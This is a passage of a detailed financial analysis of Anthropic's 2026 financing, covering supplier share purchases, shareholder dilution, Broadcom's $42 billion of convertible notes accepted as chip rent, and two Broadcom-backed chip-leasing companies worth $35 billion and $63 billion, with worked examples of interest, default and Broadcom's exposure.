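The suppliers' share purchases in November could fund only a small part of what Anthropic is due to pay them over the next decade. Anthropic has promised at least $121.3 billion to Google and $47.2 billion to Microsoft, and it owes Broadcom about $125.2 billion in rent under one lease arrangement. Those three companies paid $12 billion for their shares, about 4% of the combined $293.7 billion. Public investors, who don't sell chips to Anthropic, bought more than three times as much stock as all seven suppliers together, at the same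 price.

Amazon's position is more lopsided, because on 30 September it valued its notes and preferred stock at $238.7 billion, more than twice the minimum that Anthropic has promised to spend with it. Amazon may now have more to lose from a fall in Anthropic's valuation than from losing Anthropic as a customer.

### How much the other shareholders gave up

Dilution is the fall in a shareholder's percentage ownership when a company issues new shares to others. An investor who owned 10% of Anthropic just before the offering would have had about 1.17 billion shares, counting preferred stock as common shares but leaving out Amazon's notes.

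At the offering, Anthropic issued about 1.1 billion shares to the public, 313 million to the seven suppliers and 293 million to Amazon for the notes that converted. This brought the total to 13.37 billion shares and reduced the investor's holding to 8.7%. The holding will fall to 7.8% once the rest of Amazon's notes convert. The prospectus also lists shares that Anthropic may issue for other purposes, such as employee stock awards and its donation-matching program. If Anthropic issues all of them, the holding will fall to about 6.4%.

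This is also why published valuations of Anthropic differ so much. Multiplying $83 by the shares outstanding gives $1.11 trillion. Including all the shares Anthropic may still have to issue gives about $1.51 trillion, and Amazon's rollover notes account for about $128 billion of the difference.

Each share issued for Amazon's notes costs the investor more than a share sold in November, which the percentages don't show. Anthropic received $83 before fees for each share it sold in November, so the investor has a smaller part of a company with about $117 billion more in cash. For each share that Amazon gets from its notes, Anthropic received about $3.37, between 2023 and 2025. Amazon's shares from the notes were worth about $146.6 billion more at the offering than the amount it lent, and the other shareholders bear most of that difference.

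However, Amazon's terms look generous only in hindsight. Anthropic's revenue was $400 million in 2024, and few lenders would have offered a company of that size billions of dollars without asking for a share of the gains if it succeeded. If Anthropic had failed, Amazon could have lost most of its money.

The notes still to come should dilute the other shareholders much less. If Amazon and Google bought the full $35 billion and converted it at $83 a share, they would receive about 420 million shares, or about 3% of the enlarged company. That is less than a quarter of the number Amazon gets for its $6.2 billion. The actual number of shares could be higher or lower, depending on the conversion prices that Anthropic blacked out and any interest the notes earn before they convert.

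## Broadcom's $42 billion of convertible notes in place of rent

Broadcom has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's chip rent in convertible notes instead of cash. The companies set the terms in a Note Purchase Agreement that took effect on 31 March 2026. Rijo calls it the largest financing document among the exhibits to Anthropic's S-1.

A subsidiary of Anthropic leases the chips from Broadcom and owes it a fee every quarter. When a fee falls due, Anthropic can issue Broadcom a note for that amount instead of paying cash. As in the rack example, Broadcom is in effect lending Anthropic the rent, and the debt grows every quarter as interest builds up.

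### What the notes cost

The interest rate is 9% a year, or 13% on notes that Anthropic issues during what the agreement calls a Breach Period. Every quarter, Anthropic adds interest to the amount owed, at one-fourth of the annual rate. On a $1 billion note at 9%, the quarterly interest grows from $22.5 million in the first quarter to $34.3 million in the twentieth.

| Time since Anthropic issued the note | Owed at 9% | Owed at 13% |
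|---|---|---|
| Start | $1.00 billion | $1.00 billion |
| 1 year | $1.09 billion | $1.14 billion |
| 2 years | $1.19 billion | $1.29 billion |
| 3 years | $1.31 billion | $1.47 billion |
| 4 years | $1.43 billion | $1.67 billion |
| 5 years | $1.56 billion | $1.90 billion |

The cost therefore depends on how long a note stays outstanding. At 9%, interest costs Anthropic about $195 million over two years and about $561 million over five. Of the five-year total, $111 million is interest on earlier interest.

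As Rijo describes the terms, the 13% rate applies to notes issued during a Breach Period, so older notes would stay at 9%. The higher rate would add about $335 million over five years to each $1 billion of new notes. Anthropic would face it when it might have few other ways to pay.

Even 9% is well above the rate Broadcom pays to borrow. In January 2026 it sold five-year notes of its own at 4.3%. If it could borrow the whole $42 billion at that rate, it would earn about $2 billion a year on the difference for taking the risk that Anthropic doesn't repay. It would probably have to pay a higher rate, because it already had $66.7 billion of debt in May and another $42 billion would increase its debt by 63%.

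Convertible notes usually carry lower interest than ordinary loans because the lender may also profit from the shares. A 9% rate would be expensive if the right to convert were also valuable. But if the conversion price is far above the market price, that right may be worth little, and 9% would be closer to the full cost of borrowing.

### A third of the rent

Anthropic has committed to spend $125.2 billion on a five-year lease of TPU capacity, and the notes could pay for about a third of that, according to *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters story from 1 October 2026 carried by KSL. This lease makes up most of the $161.2 billion of Broadcom-related leases in the September draft of the prospectus.

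On 6 April, Anthropic (2026) announced an agreement with Google and Broadcom for several gigawatts of TPU capacity, starting in 2027. Tom's Hardware puts the amount at 3.5 gigawatts.

In a simplified example, the rent on the $125.2 billion lease is the same every quarter, about $6.26 billion. Anthropic pays it entirely in notes at 9% interest until it reaches the $42 billion limit in the seventh quarter, and pays cash after that. The example assumes that the added interest doesn't count towards the limit and that all the notes can stay outstanding until the end of the fifth year.

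| Year of the lease | Cash rent without notes | Cash rent with notes | Owed on the notes at year-end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $25.0 billion | $0 | $25.9 billion |
| 2 | $25.0 billion | $8.1 billion | $46.1 billion |
| 3 | $25.0 billion | $25.0 billion | $50.4 billion |
| 4 | $25.0 billion | $25.0 billion | $55.1 billion |
| 5 | $25.0 billion | $25.0 billion | $60.2 billion |

Anthropic keeps $42 billion in the first two years and owes $60.2 billion at the end. If it repaid the notes in cash, the lease would cost it $143.4 billion instead of $125.2 billion. That is a reasonable price if Anthropic can earn more than about 9.3% a year on the $42 billion, which is the effective interest rate with compounding. A fast-growing AI company might well manage this. But if its growth stopped after two years, it would have to resume paying full rent in cash while its debt to Broadcom kept rising.

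The timing could suit Anthropic, because rent deferred for five years from 2027 or 2028 would fall due after 2030, when its commitments are much lower. But the relief would be modest, because $42 billion is about 11% of the roughly $381 billion due between October 2027 and the end of 2030.

The rent will probably start lower and rise as Broadcom delivers more racks, so the notes could last longer than seven quarters. Anthropic may also have less rent to pay in notes than the size of the lease suggests. October's $63 billion deal puts chips into an SPV, which needs cash to repay its lenders. Broadcom describes that deal as part of a compute agreement it had already announced, so Anthropic might otherwise have been able to pay for some of those chips in notes.

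### Converting the notes or passing them on

Broadcom's notes, like Amazon's, can convert into Anthropic shares. Several conversion prices are blacked out, so the $83 offering price is used here only as an illustration. At that price, $42 billion of notes would convert into about 506 million shares, or 3.6% of Anthropic after the conversion. If interest had increased the notes to $60.2 billion and could also be converted, Broadcom would get about 725 million shares, or 5.1%. Halving the conversion price would double the number of shares.

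Like the supplier in the rack example, Broadcom would convert only if the shares did well. Suppose a $1 billion note has grown to $1.56 billion after five years and can convert into shares at $83 each. If the shares trade at $40, converting would give Broadcom only about $750 million of stock, so it would ask for the $1.56 billion. Anthropic would then have to repay the money at a time when its low share price meant that selling new shares would raise less.

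Broadcom may also name a financing partner, which would presumably take the notes and pay Broadcom cash. Broadcom would then get its rent on time, and the partner would wait for Anthropic to settle the notes. Broadcom already does something similar with customers' unpaid invoices, selling $2.35 billion of them in the six months to 3 May 2026 to get the money early.

Broadcom has good reason to want cash, because it can't pay its suppliers with Anthropic's notes. Its quarterly report for the period to 3 May lists $128.1 billion of binding purchase commitments, mainly for inventory, nearly all due in its 2027 and 2028 fiscal years. The list doesn't include the $42 billion, probably because Broadcom has promised to wait for rent rather than to pay anyone.

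An investment partner that doesn't sell chips would have no hardware of its own to favor, which could help Anthropic. But it would also have no future chip sales to protect, so it might be less willing to give Anthropic extra time.

### The restricted account and a default

In April 2026, months before the new capacity was due to start arriving, Anthropic put cash into a restricted account for Broadcom's benefit. Anthropic still owns the cash but can't spend it freely, so the account works much like a tenant's security deposit.

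Anthropic may have to add more cash to the account in certain circumstances, according to KSL. If those include a decline in Anthropic's finances, the company would have to deposit cash just when it wanted to save some by paying in notes.

Certain defaults on payments or other contract obligations could make a substantial portion of the lease payments due immediately. They could also limit Anthropic's right to use the $42 billion of notes to make those payments.

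In the example with level rent, about $75 billion of the lease remains unpaid after two years. Anthropic would normally owe $6.3 billion of that in the next quarter. If it defaulted, it could owe a large part of the $75 billion at once, on top of the $46 billion it had already put into notes. Its reserves after the November offering could have covered that, but a company that misses rent payments is unlikely to have that much left.

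The agreement does seem to let Anthropic issue notes during less serious breaches, since a 13% rate for a Breach Period would make little sense if every breach stopped it from doing so. A minor or temporary breach probably makes the notes more expensive, while a serious default restricts Anthropic's ability to issue them. Investors therefore can't assume that the $42 billion would be available in every emergency. The notes would help most when Anthropic was short of cash but still meeting its obligations.

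### No notes by the end of September

Anthropic had not issued any of these notes by 30 September 2026, when Amazon held all of its outstanding convertible notes. In the prospectus that Reuters described on 1 October, Anthropic said it did not expect to sell any to Broadcom before completing its IPO. Anthropic completed the IPO on 20 November. The new TPU capacity starts arriving in 2027, so the first large rent payments, and any notes to cover them, will probably come then.

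Anthropic may not want to use the notes even when it can. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company had spent very little of the $141 billion it had raised and had positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. The November share sales then added to its reserves. Safe investments pay much less than 9%, so a company with that much cash would lose money by keeping it and paying its rent in notes.

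Anthropic negotiated the agreement before it knew how much the IPO would raise or whether investors would want the shares. The notes now look more like a reserve for the years when its bills are largest. Anthropic pays no interest on them until it issues them, although the restricted account already ties up some of its cash.

### Broadcom as both supplier and lender

Anthropic warns in its prospectus that Broadcom's role as both hardware supplier and financing partner creates "potential conflicts of interest" that could affect Anthropic's access to compute. It adds that Broadcom's decisions about prices and hardware could leave Anthropic without enough capacity. Anthropic declined to comment to Reuters on the arrangement, and Broadcom did not comment.

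Broadcom may have a conflict of interest over the price of the chips because it is both the seller and the lender. When a customer needs a bank loan to buy equipment, the customer has a reason to bargain hard and the bank has a reason to check that the equipment is worth the money. Broadcom could offer generous credit and recover the cost through higher rent, or charge high interest on cheap chips, so the 9% rate alone doesn't show how expensive the financing is.

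The price of each chip pod, a large group of TPUs wired together, would help outsiders judge this, but Anthropic blacked it out. SEC rules let a company omit such details if they are not material and the company treats them as private or confidential. The price seems fairly important to investors because it helps determine a $125.2 billion bill, although they can see the total.

Another conflict could arise if Anthropic got into difficulty. Suppose Broadcom held $40 billion of Anthropic's notes and had another batch of racks ready. It might hold the racks back to avoid lending even more, and Anthropic would lose capacity because of its debt. Or it might deliver them on easy terms, hoping the extra revenue would help Anthropic repay the notes. A supplier without a loan to protect would mostly consider whether Anthropic could pay for the new racks.

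The loan could also work in Anthropic's favor. Broadcom also develops custom chips for OpenAI, under what the two companies announced as a 10-gigawatt program. If there were too few chips for both customers, Broadcom would have an added reason to supply the one that owed it money. Anthropic doesn't depend on Broadcom for all its compute, since it also rents capacity from Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX, but it would be hard to replace a $125.2 billion lease quickly.

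Robert Leitao, a managing partner at the investment bank Rothschild & Co, worries about how much financing now depends on a few companies. He told Reuters there was "quite a concentrated bet" on two companies, presumably Anthropic and OpenAI, earning enough to support it all. The notes add to this concentration. If Anthropic failed, Broadcom would lose future sales, as a supplier paid in cash would, but it might also not collect rent for chips that Anthropic had already used.

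Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research, sees the arrangement as a response to competition. Nvidia has used its financial strength to help customers buy its chips, and he says Broadcom has to do the same. If he is right, the terms partly reflect what Broadcom must offer to win business from Nvidia, so its willingness to lend is weaker evidence that Anthropic is a safe borrower.

In return, Broadcom gets a very large customer. Analysts at the bank Mizuho estimated in the spring that Broadcom would earn $21 billion of AI revenue from Anthropic in 2026 and $42 billion in 2027, according to Tom's Hardware. The second figure matches the limit on the notes only by coincidence. Broadcom projects about $115 billion of revenue from AI chips in its 2027 fiscal year and $230 billion in 2028, KSL reports. If both forecasts are roughly right, Anthropic will provide more than a third of Broadcom's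 AI revenue in 2027.

Broadcom needs sales on that scale to use the $128.1 billion of goods it has promised to buy. A five-year lease makes those purchases less risky if Anthropic can pay, but it also makes Broadcom more dependent on a small group of buyers. Broadcom estimates that its five largest end customers already provided about 45% of its revenue in the quarter to 3 May, up from 40% a year earlier. It warns that losing any of them could seriously hurt its business.

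Broadcom could probably survive if Anthropic never repaid the notes. Its operations generated $10.5 billion of cash in that quarter, so the full $42 billion equals about a year of cash at that pace. Broadcom would have spent less than $42 billion, because the rent includes its profit. Its semiconductor business had direct costs of about 30 cents per dollar of revenue, though the figure is probably higher for racks because they include parts from other companies. Broadcom's investors would still lose income they had been counting on, and the shares Broadcom could claim for the notes would probably be worth little by then.

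## The first chip-leasing company: $35 billion in June 2026

When Anthropic pays its rent in notes, Broadcom has to wait for the money. In June 2026 Broadcom arranged a deal that shifts this wait to outside investors, who agreed to lend $34.5 billion to a new chip-leasing company. The company buys racks of TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom promised to cover most of the lenders' losses if Anthropic stops paying.

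Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone announced the deal on 9 June in a statement published by Apollo (2026). AI XPV Platform is the name of both the leasing company and a much larger plan to finance chips in the same way. Those involved called the first deal "Big Sky", according to The Paypers.

### How the money moves

Broadcom had arranged to buy the racks and lease them to a customer before the lenders came in. It says in its quarterly report that on 8 June it arranged for an investor partner to take on certain agreements to purchase AI racks, along with the leases to a customer. Broadcom names neither party, but the terms match those of AI XPV Platform and Anthropic.

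Atlas SP Partners, Apollo's structured finance unit, set up the leasing company. It also invested $800 million, which in effect makes it the owner, according to *Apollo wraps up $35B debt to buy AI chips for Anthropic*, a Bloomberg story reprinted by Communications Today. The loans bring the company's total funding to $35.3 billion. Atlas supplied only about 2% of this, so the lenders and Broadcom bear nearly all the risk.

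The company is buying more than 1 gigawatt of TPU systems. These are probably Ironwood chips, a recent generation of TPU. Anthropic is due to install 1 gigawatt of Ironwood chips in 2026, according to AlphaSense's *Broadcom Inc Earnings*. The racks go into data centers run by Fluidstack, a cloud company. Anthropic's rent repays the loans.

The parties have not published the rent, but the size of the debt gives a rough idea of it. At interest rates of 5.75% on all the senior debt and 8.5% on the junior debt, repaying $34.5 billion in equal monthly installments over five years would take about $8 billion a year. The total would be about $40 billion, including $5.6 billion in interest. The actual rent may be higher, because Atlas will want a return on its $800 million. It could be lower if the lenders expect to recover part of their money by selling the used racks.

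The deal changed little after late May, when The Next Web (2026) reported that the investors planned to lend $36 billion, with Broadcom supporting about $31 billion of it. In the final version, Broadcom supports $30 billion.

### Sixteen releases of cash

The lenders committed the full amount in June but are paying it out as Broadcom delivers the racks. They will make about 16 releases, averaging about $2.2 billion, over a little more than a year. Epoch AI expects them to have paid out around $24 billion by the summer of 2027.

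This schedule protects the lenders. If Anthropic defaulted after four average releases, the lenders would have lent about $8.6 billion and would have a claim on the racks bought with that money. If they had lent the full $34.5 billion at the start, all of it would be at risk while most of the racks did not yet exist.

Anthropic gets some certainty in return. Apollo's law firm, Latham & Watkins, calls the capital "committed, certain" in *Latham Represents Apollo in US$35 Billion Capital Solution for Broadcom AI XPV* (2026). But the conditions for each release of funds are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether the lenders could stop paying if Anthropic's finances worsened partway through.

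Broadcom's potential loss also grows as the racks arrive and shrinks as Anthropic pays its rent. Broadcom puts its maximum exposure at $29 billion, slightly less than the $30 billion of debt it supports. This is probably because Anthropic will have repaid part of the early loans before the lenders make the last ones.

As a simplified example, suppose the lenders release the $30 billion of supported debt in 16 equal monthly amounts, and Anthropic's rent repays each amount over the following five years at 5.75% interest.

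| Time since the first release | Supported debt still owed |
|---|---|
| 6 months | $12.6 billion |
| 1 year | $22.2 billion |
| 15 months (last release) | $26.7 billion |
| 2 years | $22.6 billion |
| 3 years | $16.8 billion |
| 4 years | $10.7 billion |
| 5 years | $4.2 billion |

The peak in the example is lower than $29 billion, perhaps because the real releases start more slowly. Equal monthly releases of the $34.5 billion would total about $28 billion after a year, while Epoch AI expects $24 billion. If more of the money is released late, Anthropic will have repaid less of it by the time the last racks arrive.

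### Three layers of debt

The lenders hold three kinds of notes, which differ in their interest rate and in who stands behind them:

| Layer | Amount | Interest rate | Broadcom's support | Known buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 (senior) | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Yes | A group of banks |
| A2 (senior) | $24 billion | 5.75% | Yes | Institutions, including Apollo's insurer Athene |
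| B (junior) | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | No | |

The B notes and Atlas's $800 million, which together make up 15% of the funding, would absorb the first losses. If Anthropic defaulted just after the racks arrived, Broadcom would have to pay only if the racks sold for less than about 85% of their original price, leaving aside fees and unpaid interest.

This kind of lending suits insurers such as Athene because they owe their customers money over many years and want high-quality debt that pays steadily. Apollo and its partners sold about half of the $34.5 billion to other investors and presumably kept the rest in their own funds and affiliates.

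### What happens if Anthropic stops paying

A default would play out in roughly this order:

1. Anthropic misses its rent for a certain period. The length of this period is not public.
2. Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold.
3. If the racks are sold, the money goes first to the A1 and A2 lenders.
4. If that isn't enough, Broadcom pays the rest of what the leasing company owes them.
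5. If money is left after A1 and A2, the B lenders get it, and Atlas comes last.

The amounts depend mainly on the resale price. Suppose Anthropic defaults soon after the last release, when the leasing company owes about $27 billion on A1 and A2 and $4 billion on B. The racks cost about $35 billion.

| Racks sell for | Broadcom pays | B lenders recover |
|---|---|---|
| $31 billion | $0 | $4 billion |
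| $29 billion | $0 | $2 billion |
| $20 billion | $7 billion | $0 |
| $10 billion | $17 billion | $0 |

In all four cases the A1 and A2 lenders get back the full $27 billion, provided that Broadcom itself can pay.

The resale price could be low. Bank of America analysts say Broadcom's custom chips have no mature resale market, according to Longport's *Concerns Over Debt Risk Prompt Bank of America to Downgrade Broadcom*. A seller of used Nvidia GPUs could approach almost any AI company, but far fewer companies are set up to use TPUs. Google would be an obvious buyer, but if it were the only serious one, it would have little reason to offer a good price.

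Taking over the lease could therefore be the better choice for Broadcom. It would pay the rent in installments instead of a large bill at once, and it might find another AI company to use the racks. The B lenders might also benefit, because the full rent is meant to repay them as well.

Lenders had seen a similar promise from Meta about the value of Hyperion, its data center in Louisiana. The bonds that financed the site have traded in line with Meta's own debt. But Hyperion is a building, and buildings usually stay useful for much longer than chips. Meta also made the promise for its own facility, whereas Broadcom is backing a customer.

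### What Broadcom's support is worth

The interest rates on A2 and B suggest how much Broadcom's promise saves. The B lenders, who have no support, charge 8.5%, 2.75 percentage points more than the A2 lenders. On $24 billion, that difference is $660 million a year.

Epoch AI treats the 2.75 points as an upper bound because the A2 lenders have two advantages over the B lenders. Broadcom covers their losses, and the leasing company repays them first. Without Broadcom, the A2 lenders would still have first claim on the rent and the racks, so they would probably accept less than 8.5%. At 7%, for instance, Broadcom's support would account for only 1.25 points, or $300 million a year.

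The saving also shrinks as Anthropic's rent pays down the debt. If the $24 billion is repaid in equal monthly installments, the saving totals about $1.9 billion over five years, not the $3.3 billion that $660 million a year would produce.

The B lenders may be earning slightly more than 8.5%. Bloomberg reported that they paid full price for their notes, but The Paypers, following the Financial Times, puts the price at 98 to 99 cents on the dollar. With monthly repayments, that discount would raise their return to between about 8.9% and 9.4%, and the upper bound to between $760 million and $870 million a year.

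All these estimates assume that Anthropic could have borrowed the other $24 billion at about the rate it paid on B, which is doubtful. Finding lenders for $4.5 billion of unsupported debt is much easier than finding them for $28.5 billion, and some insurers could not have bought the A2 notes without an investment-grade rating. Broadcom's support may have mattered more for the amount Anthropic could raise than for the interest it saved.

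Even with that support, the A2 lenders charge nearly 1.5 percentage points more than the 4.3% Broadcom paid on its own five-year notes in January. Market rates may have changed by June, and the A2 lenders might have to wait for a sale of the racks before Broadcom pays them. The A2 rate may not match what outside investors would demand, because Apollo arranged the deal and Apollo's own insurer bought some of the notes.

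### Ratings and trading since June

The A1 and A2 notes received private ratings in the middle of the investment-grade range. Those ratings depend largely on Broadcom's backing, and S&P rates Broadcom A-. KBRA rated Anthropic itself one notch below investment grade in June.

S&P called the deal credit negative for Broadcom, meaning that it weakens the company's finances from a lender's point of view, but left the A- rating unchanged, according to *Understanding Broadcom's $35 Billion AI Financing and Its Implications for Investors* (Miller, 2026). S&P also includes the residual value support in its measure of Broadcom's debt, even though Broadcom has not borrowed the money. Moody's, another rating agency, has warned that accumulating more such promises would limit Broadcom's financial flexibility, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. In August, Bank of America lowered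 its recommendation on Broadcom's debt to neutral.

The notes began as a private placement, a sale to a small group of investors who usually hold what they buy. After each release, some of the notes can move to the 144A market, where large institutions trade debt that the general public cannot buy. Benzinga's *Apollo And Blackstone Just Turned Broadcom, Anthropic's AI Chip Bet* (2026) puts the amount available for trading at roughly $15 billion by early 2027. No trading prices for the notes seem to be public yet.

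Anthropic's next chip deal gives one indirect sign that lenders have become more demanding. In October, Anthropic was offering Blackstone more than 10% on the deal's unsupported debt, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic Offers Blackstone Over 10% Yield on a Junk-Rated Chip Deal* (2026), which relays a post on X. That deal was also much larger, so the higher rate doesn't prove investors had lost confidence in the June notes.

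### The plan for 20 gigawatts

Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone want to use the same structure for more than 20 gigawatts of capacity through 2028. The customers would be leading AI labs such as Anthropic and OpenAI, according to the announcement. At the first deal's price of about $35 billion per gigawatt, 20 gigawatts would cost around $700 billion.

Most of that capacity would probably go to Anthropic. Broadcom said on its September earnings call that it expected Anthropic to install 1 gigawatt of Broadcom chips in 2026, 5 gigawatts in 2027 and another 10 gigawatts in 2028. It expected OpenAI to install 1.3 gigawatts in 2027 and saw a path to more than 5. If OpenAI's 5 gigawatts include the 1.3, the two labs would reach about 21 gigawatts, with roughly three-quarters going to Anthropic. Other sources may fund some of those chips, but the figures fit the size of the plan.

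Because Anthropic is the platform's main tenant, adding more deals mostly increases how much depends on one company, whereas leasing to many labs would spread the risk of a tenant failing. Bank of America raised this concern in August, when Anthropic was the only confirmed tenant and OpenAI was a potential one.

The same analysts estimated that Broadcom's exposure across the platform could peak at $370 billion, and that Broadcom could lose up to $42 billion in an extreme case. The maximum exposures on twenty deals like the first would total $580 billion, but Broadcom would not face all of it at once, because Anthropic would be paying off the early deals while the later ones were starting.

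Epoch AI expects the first deals to make later ones easier. They give lenders tested contracts and market prices to work from, and every rent payment adds to the evidence that Anthropic pays on time. If these deals go well, more institutions may join and accept lower rates.

Lenders will have to make most of their decisions while that evidence is still limited. The first racks began arriving in mid-2026, so by the end of 2028 Anthropic will have paid rent on them for about two and a half years. The first five-year leases end in 2031. Unless Anthropic defaults or returns racks early, lenders will have to finance the full 20 gigawatts before they know what a used rack from the platform sells for.

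## The second chip-leasing company: $63 billion in October 2026

On 26 October 2026, less than five months after the June deal, Broadcom and four financial firms announced $63 billion of financing for a new chip-leasing company. The company will buy Broadcom's AI chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic. This batch of chips is almost twice as large as the one in the June deal, and deliveries start in 2027.

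Bank of America, Citi and Morgan Stanley are arranging the senior debt, and Blackstone is providing junior debt. Broadcom has promised residual value support equal to the senior debt. The equipment is most likely part of the 3.5 gigawatts in the April agreement. According to Broadcom's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026), that capacity depends on success, presumably Anthropic's commercial success. At the June deal's price per gigawatt, $63 billion would buy 1.8 gigawatts, about half of the April total.

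The announcement didn't give amounts or interest rates for the two kinds of debt. On 27 October Broadcom filed another Form 8-K, the report US companies file with the SEC after major events. The filing was made under Item 2.03, which covers new debts and off-balance-sheet obligations, according to AiSeek's *Broadcom filing follows a $63 billion financing plan for Anthropic AI capacity* (2026). Broadcom may have to repay much of the $63 billion if Anthropic defaults, even though Broadcom isn't the borrower.

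### The size and price of each layer

Two people familiar with the deal told Reuters that the senior debt is about $43.5 billion, or 69% of the total, according to KSL's *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*. That leaves up to $19.5 billion of junior debt. 董's *630亿美元，史上最大规模AI基建融资！*, a Chinese summary of Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg reports, puts the senior debt at about $42 billion and the junior debt at about $18 billion. Those figures total only $60 billion and match the split in an earlier version of the plan, so the Reuters figure is probably closer to the final terms.

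| Layer | Amount | Lenders | Interest rate | Broadcom's support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior | About $43.5 billion | A group of banks, later also bond investors | Not public | Yes |
| Junior | $18 billion to $19.5 billion | Blackstone ($9 billion) and others | Reportedly more than 10% | No |

Blackstone is the only provider of what the announcement calls the "committed portion" of the junior debt, which implies that nobody had yet promised the rest. If Blackstone's part is $9 billion, as the Journal reported, another $9 billion to $10.5 billion had no firm lender when the companies announced the deal. Early in October the organizers reportedly planned to wait for Anthropic's IPO before raising the junior debt. The IPO and the sale of shares to suppliers have since brought Anthropic about $117 billion, which should make it easier to find lenders. The companies haven't said whether the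 leasing company would buy fewer chips if nobody lent the rest.

The rate of more than 10% comes from a post on X, so it is less certain than the amounts. If it is right, the increase since June may partly reflect higher market rates and the need to raise about four times as much unsupported debt.

The cost to Anthropic depends more on the senior rate than the junior rate, because the senior debt is more than twice as large. If the senior lenders charge 6.5%, about 1.5 points more than the US government was paying on ten-year debt in late October, and the junior lenders charge 10%, the average rate would be 7.6%. Repaying $63 billion in equal monthly installments over five years would then take about $15 billion a year, or $76 billion in total. With an average rate one point lower, the total would be $74 billion. Anthropic's rent therefore depends much more on the price of the chips than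 on a one-point change in the interest rate.

### How the $60 billion plan changed

The reported size of the deal changed over the two months before the announcement. In August, *Broadcom reportedly seeking up to $100B in debt financing* (Deutscher, 2026) relayed a report that Broadcom wanted as much as $100 billion. Within a day, *Broadcom seeks $60bn of debt for Anthropic's chips* (Dina, 2026) put the target at more than $60 billion and said Apollo and Blackstone were in the talks. By early October, the plan was to raise $60 billion for chips for Anthropic and other companies, according to *Broadcom lines up $60 billion financing package to fund AI chips* (The American Bazaar, 2026).

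The final deal is $3 billion larger, and Anthropic is its only tenant. Broadcom was reportedly planning a separate $30 billion financing for OpenAI, which may be why the other companies dropped out. Apollo, which arranged the June deal, isn't among the four firms in the announcement.

The interest rate also went up. According to the Journal, some banks considered leaving in the final weeks because market rates were rising, AI lending looked riskier, and they didn't think they were earning enough for the risk. Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, spent the last weekend negotiating with bank executives and kept the banks in by accepting a higher rate and promising them better protection against losses. The reports don't describe that protection. It may have been the increase in supported debt from about $42 billion to $43.5 billion, but that would only have kept pace with the larger deal.

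The banks plan to keep only part of their loans and sell about $21 billion of investment-grade bonds, roughly half of the senior debt, no earlier than the first quarter of 2027. The bonds would run for about five years and repay investors gradually, as Anthropic pays its rent.

Until then the banks bear a risk, because they have agreed to cap the interest rate. If market rates rise above the cap before the sale, bond investors will pay less than full price, and the banks will have to accept a loss or keep the loans. The cap gives Anthropic some protection from rising rates, which may be another reason the banks wanted more money.

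### What Broadcom pays after a default

If Anthropic defaults and the equipment sells for less than 72.5% of the lease balance, Broadcom has to cover the difference. Shao illustrates this with a balance of $100 and a sale at $60, which would cost Broadcom $12.50. The table adds a higher and a lower sale price. It assumes the senior lenders are owed $72.50 of the $100 and the junior lenders the other $27.50, and it leaves out the cost of the sale.

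| Equipment sells for | Broadcom pays | Senior lenders recover | Junior lenders recover | Lenders' total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | $0 | $72.50 | $7.50 | $20.00 |
| $60 | $12.50 | $72.50 | $0 | $27.50 |
| $30 | $42.50 | $72.50 | $0 | $27.50 |

At a sale price of $80, the sale repays the senior lenders, so Broadcom owes nothing, even though the junior lenders lose $20. At $60, the junior lenders have lost everything and Broadcom has started to pay. If the price drops another $30, Broadcom pays the full $30 and the lenders lose no more.

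The junior lenders bear the first $27.50 of any loss and Broadcom bears the rest. Under the June terms, Broadcom would have had to start paying if new racks sold for less than about 85% of their cost. The October terms give Broadcom a larger cushion but put much more money at risk without its support, which probably helps explain why the junior lenders want a higher rate.

### The $43 billion maximum

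Broadcom's maximum liability will reach about $43 billion once all the equipment is in use, according to Shao, who cites the company's disclosures. Broadcom would owe that much only if Anthropic defaulted at that point and the equipment were worthless. If the equipment sold for $20 billion, Broadcom would pay about $23 billion.

The lease balance probably includes only the rent that pays for the equipment, not interest for future years. At 72.5%, a maximum of $43 billion implies a balance of about $59 billion, while Anthropic's rent over five years could come to $76 billion.

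The senior debt reported by Reuters, $43.5 billion, is exactly 72.5% of $60 billion, which suggests a similar balance. The other $3 billion of the deal may cover fees and interest during the deliveries, or it may be the owner's investment, which would make the junior debt smaller than $19.5 billion.

As in the June deal, Broadcom's risk grows as the racks arrive and shrinks as Anthropic pays its rent. Suppose, for simplicity, that all the racks arrive at once and Anthropic pays the same rent every month for five years, at 7.6% interest. Broadcom's maximum exposure would fall from $43 billion to about $36 billion after one year, $28 billion after two and $19 billion after three.

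Broadcom would owe nothing if the used racks sold for at least those amounts. After two years, for instance, the threshold would be $28 billion, a little under half of the racks' original cost. Whether they could sell for that much depends on who else can use TPUs.

The June deal could require Broadcom to pay as much as $29 billion, bringing the maximum for the two promises together to $72 billion. That is nearly seven times the cash its operations generated in the spring quarter. The actual peak should be lower, because Anthropic will already be paying down the June leases while the new racks arrive. Broadcom says in its filing that it has a low chance of having to pay on the October deal.

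### The deal runs beside the convertible notes

The $63 billion deal does not replace the convertible notes that Broadcom has agreed to accept as rent. Anthropic's S-1, which became public on the day of the announcement, still included Broadcom's $42 billion commitment. The announcement doesn't mention the notes or lower their limit, and AiSeek treats the two as separate.

They also work in opposite ways. With the leasing company, Broadcom doesn't have to wait for its money, but Anthropic can't put off its rent.

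The deal may still reduce how much Anthropic can use the notes. The September draft includes $161.2 billion of Broadcom-related leases, of which one $125.2 billion lease allows payment in notes. The remaining amount, about $36 billion, is close to the size of the June deal, so the October chips are probably part of the $125.2 billion lease. Their delivery dates also fit that lease.

If the $125.2 billion of rent includes the October leases, about $76 billion of it would go to the leasing company in cash, leaving about $49 billion. Anthropic could still issue the full $42 billion of notes, but only by paying about 86% of the remaining rent with them. If the October leases are separate, Anthropic would have much more rent that it could pay with notes.

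Anthropic may also prefer the leasing company because its financing is cheaper. The notes cost 9% a year, while the average rate in the example above is 7.6%, because Broadcom's support lowers the rate on the senior debt enough to outweigh the expensive junior debt. The notes are still the better choice when Anthropic needs to save cash.

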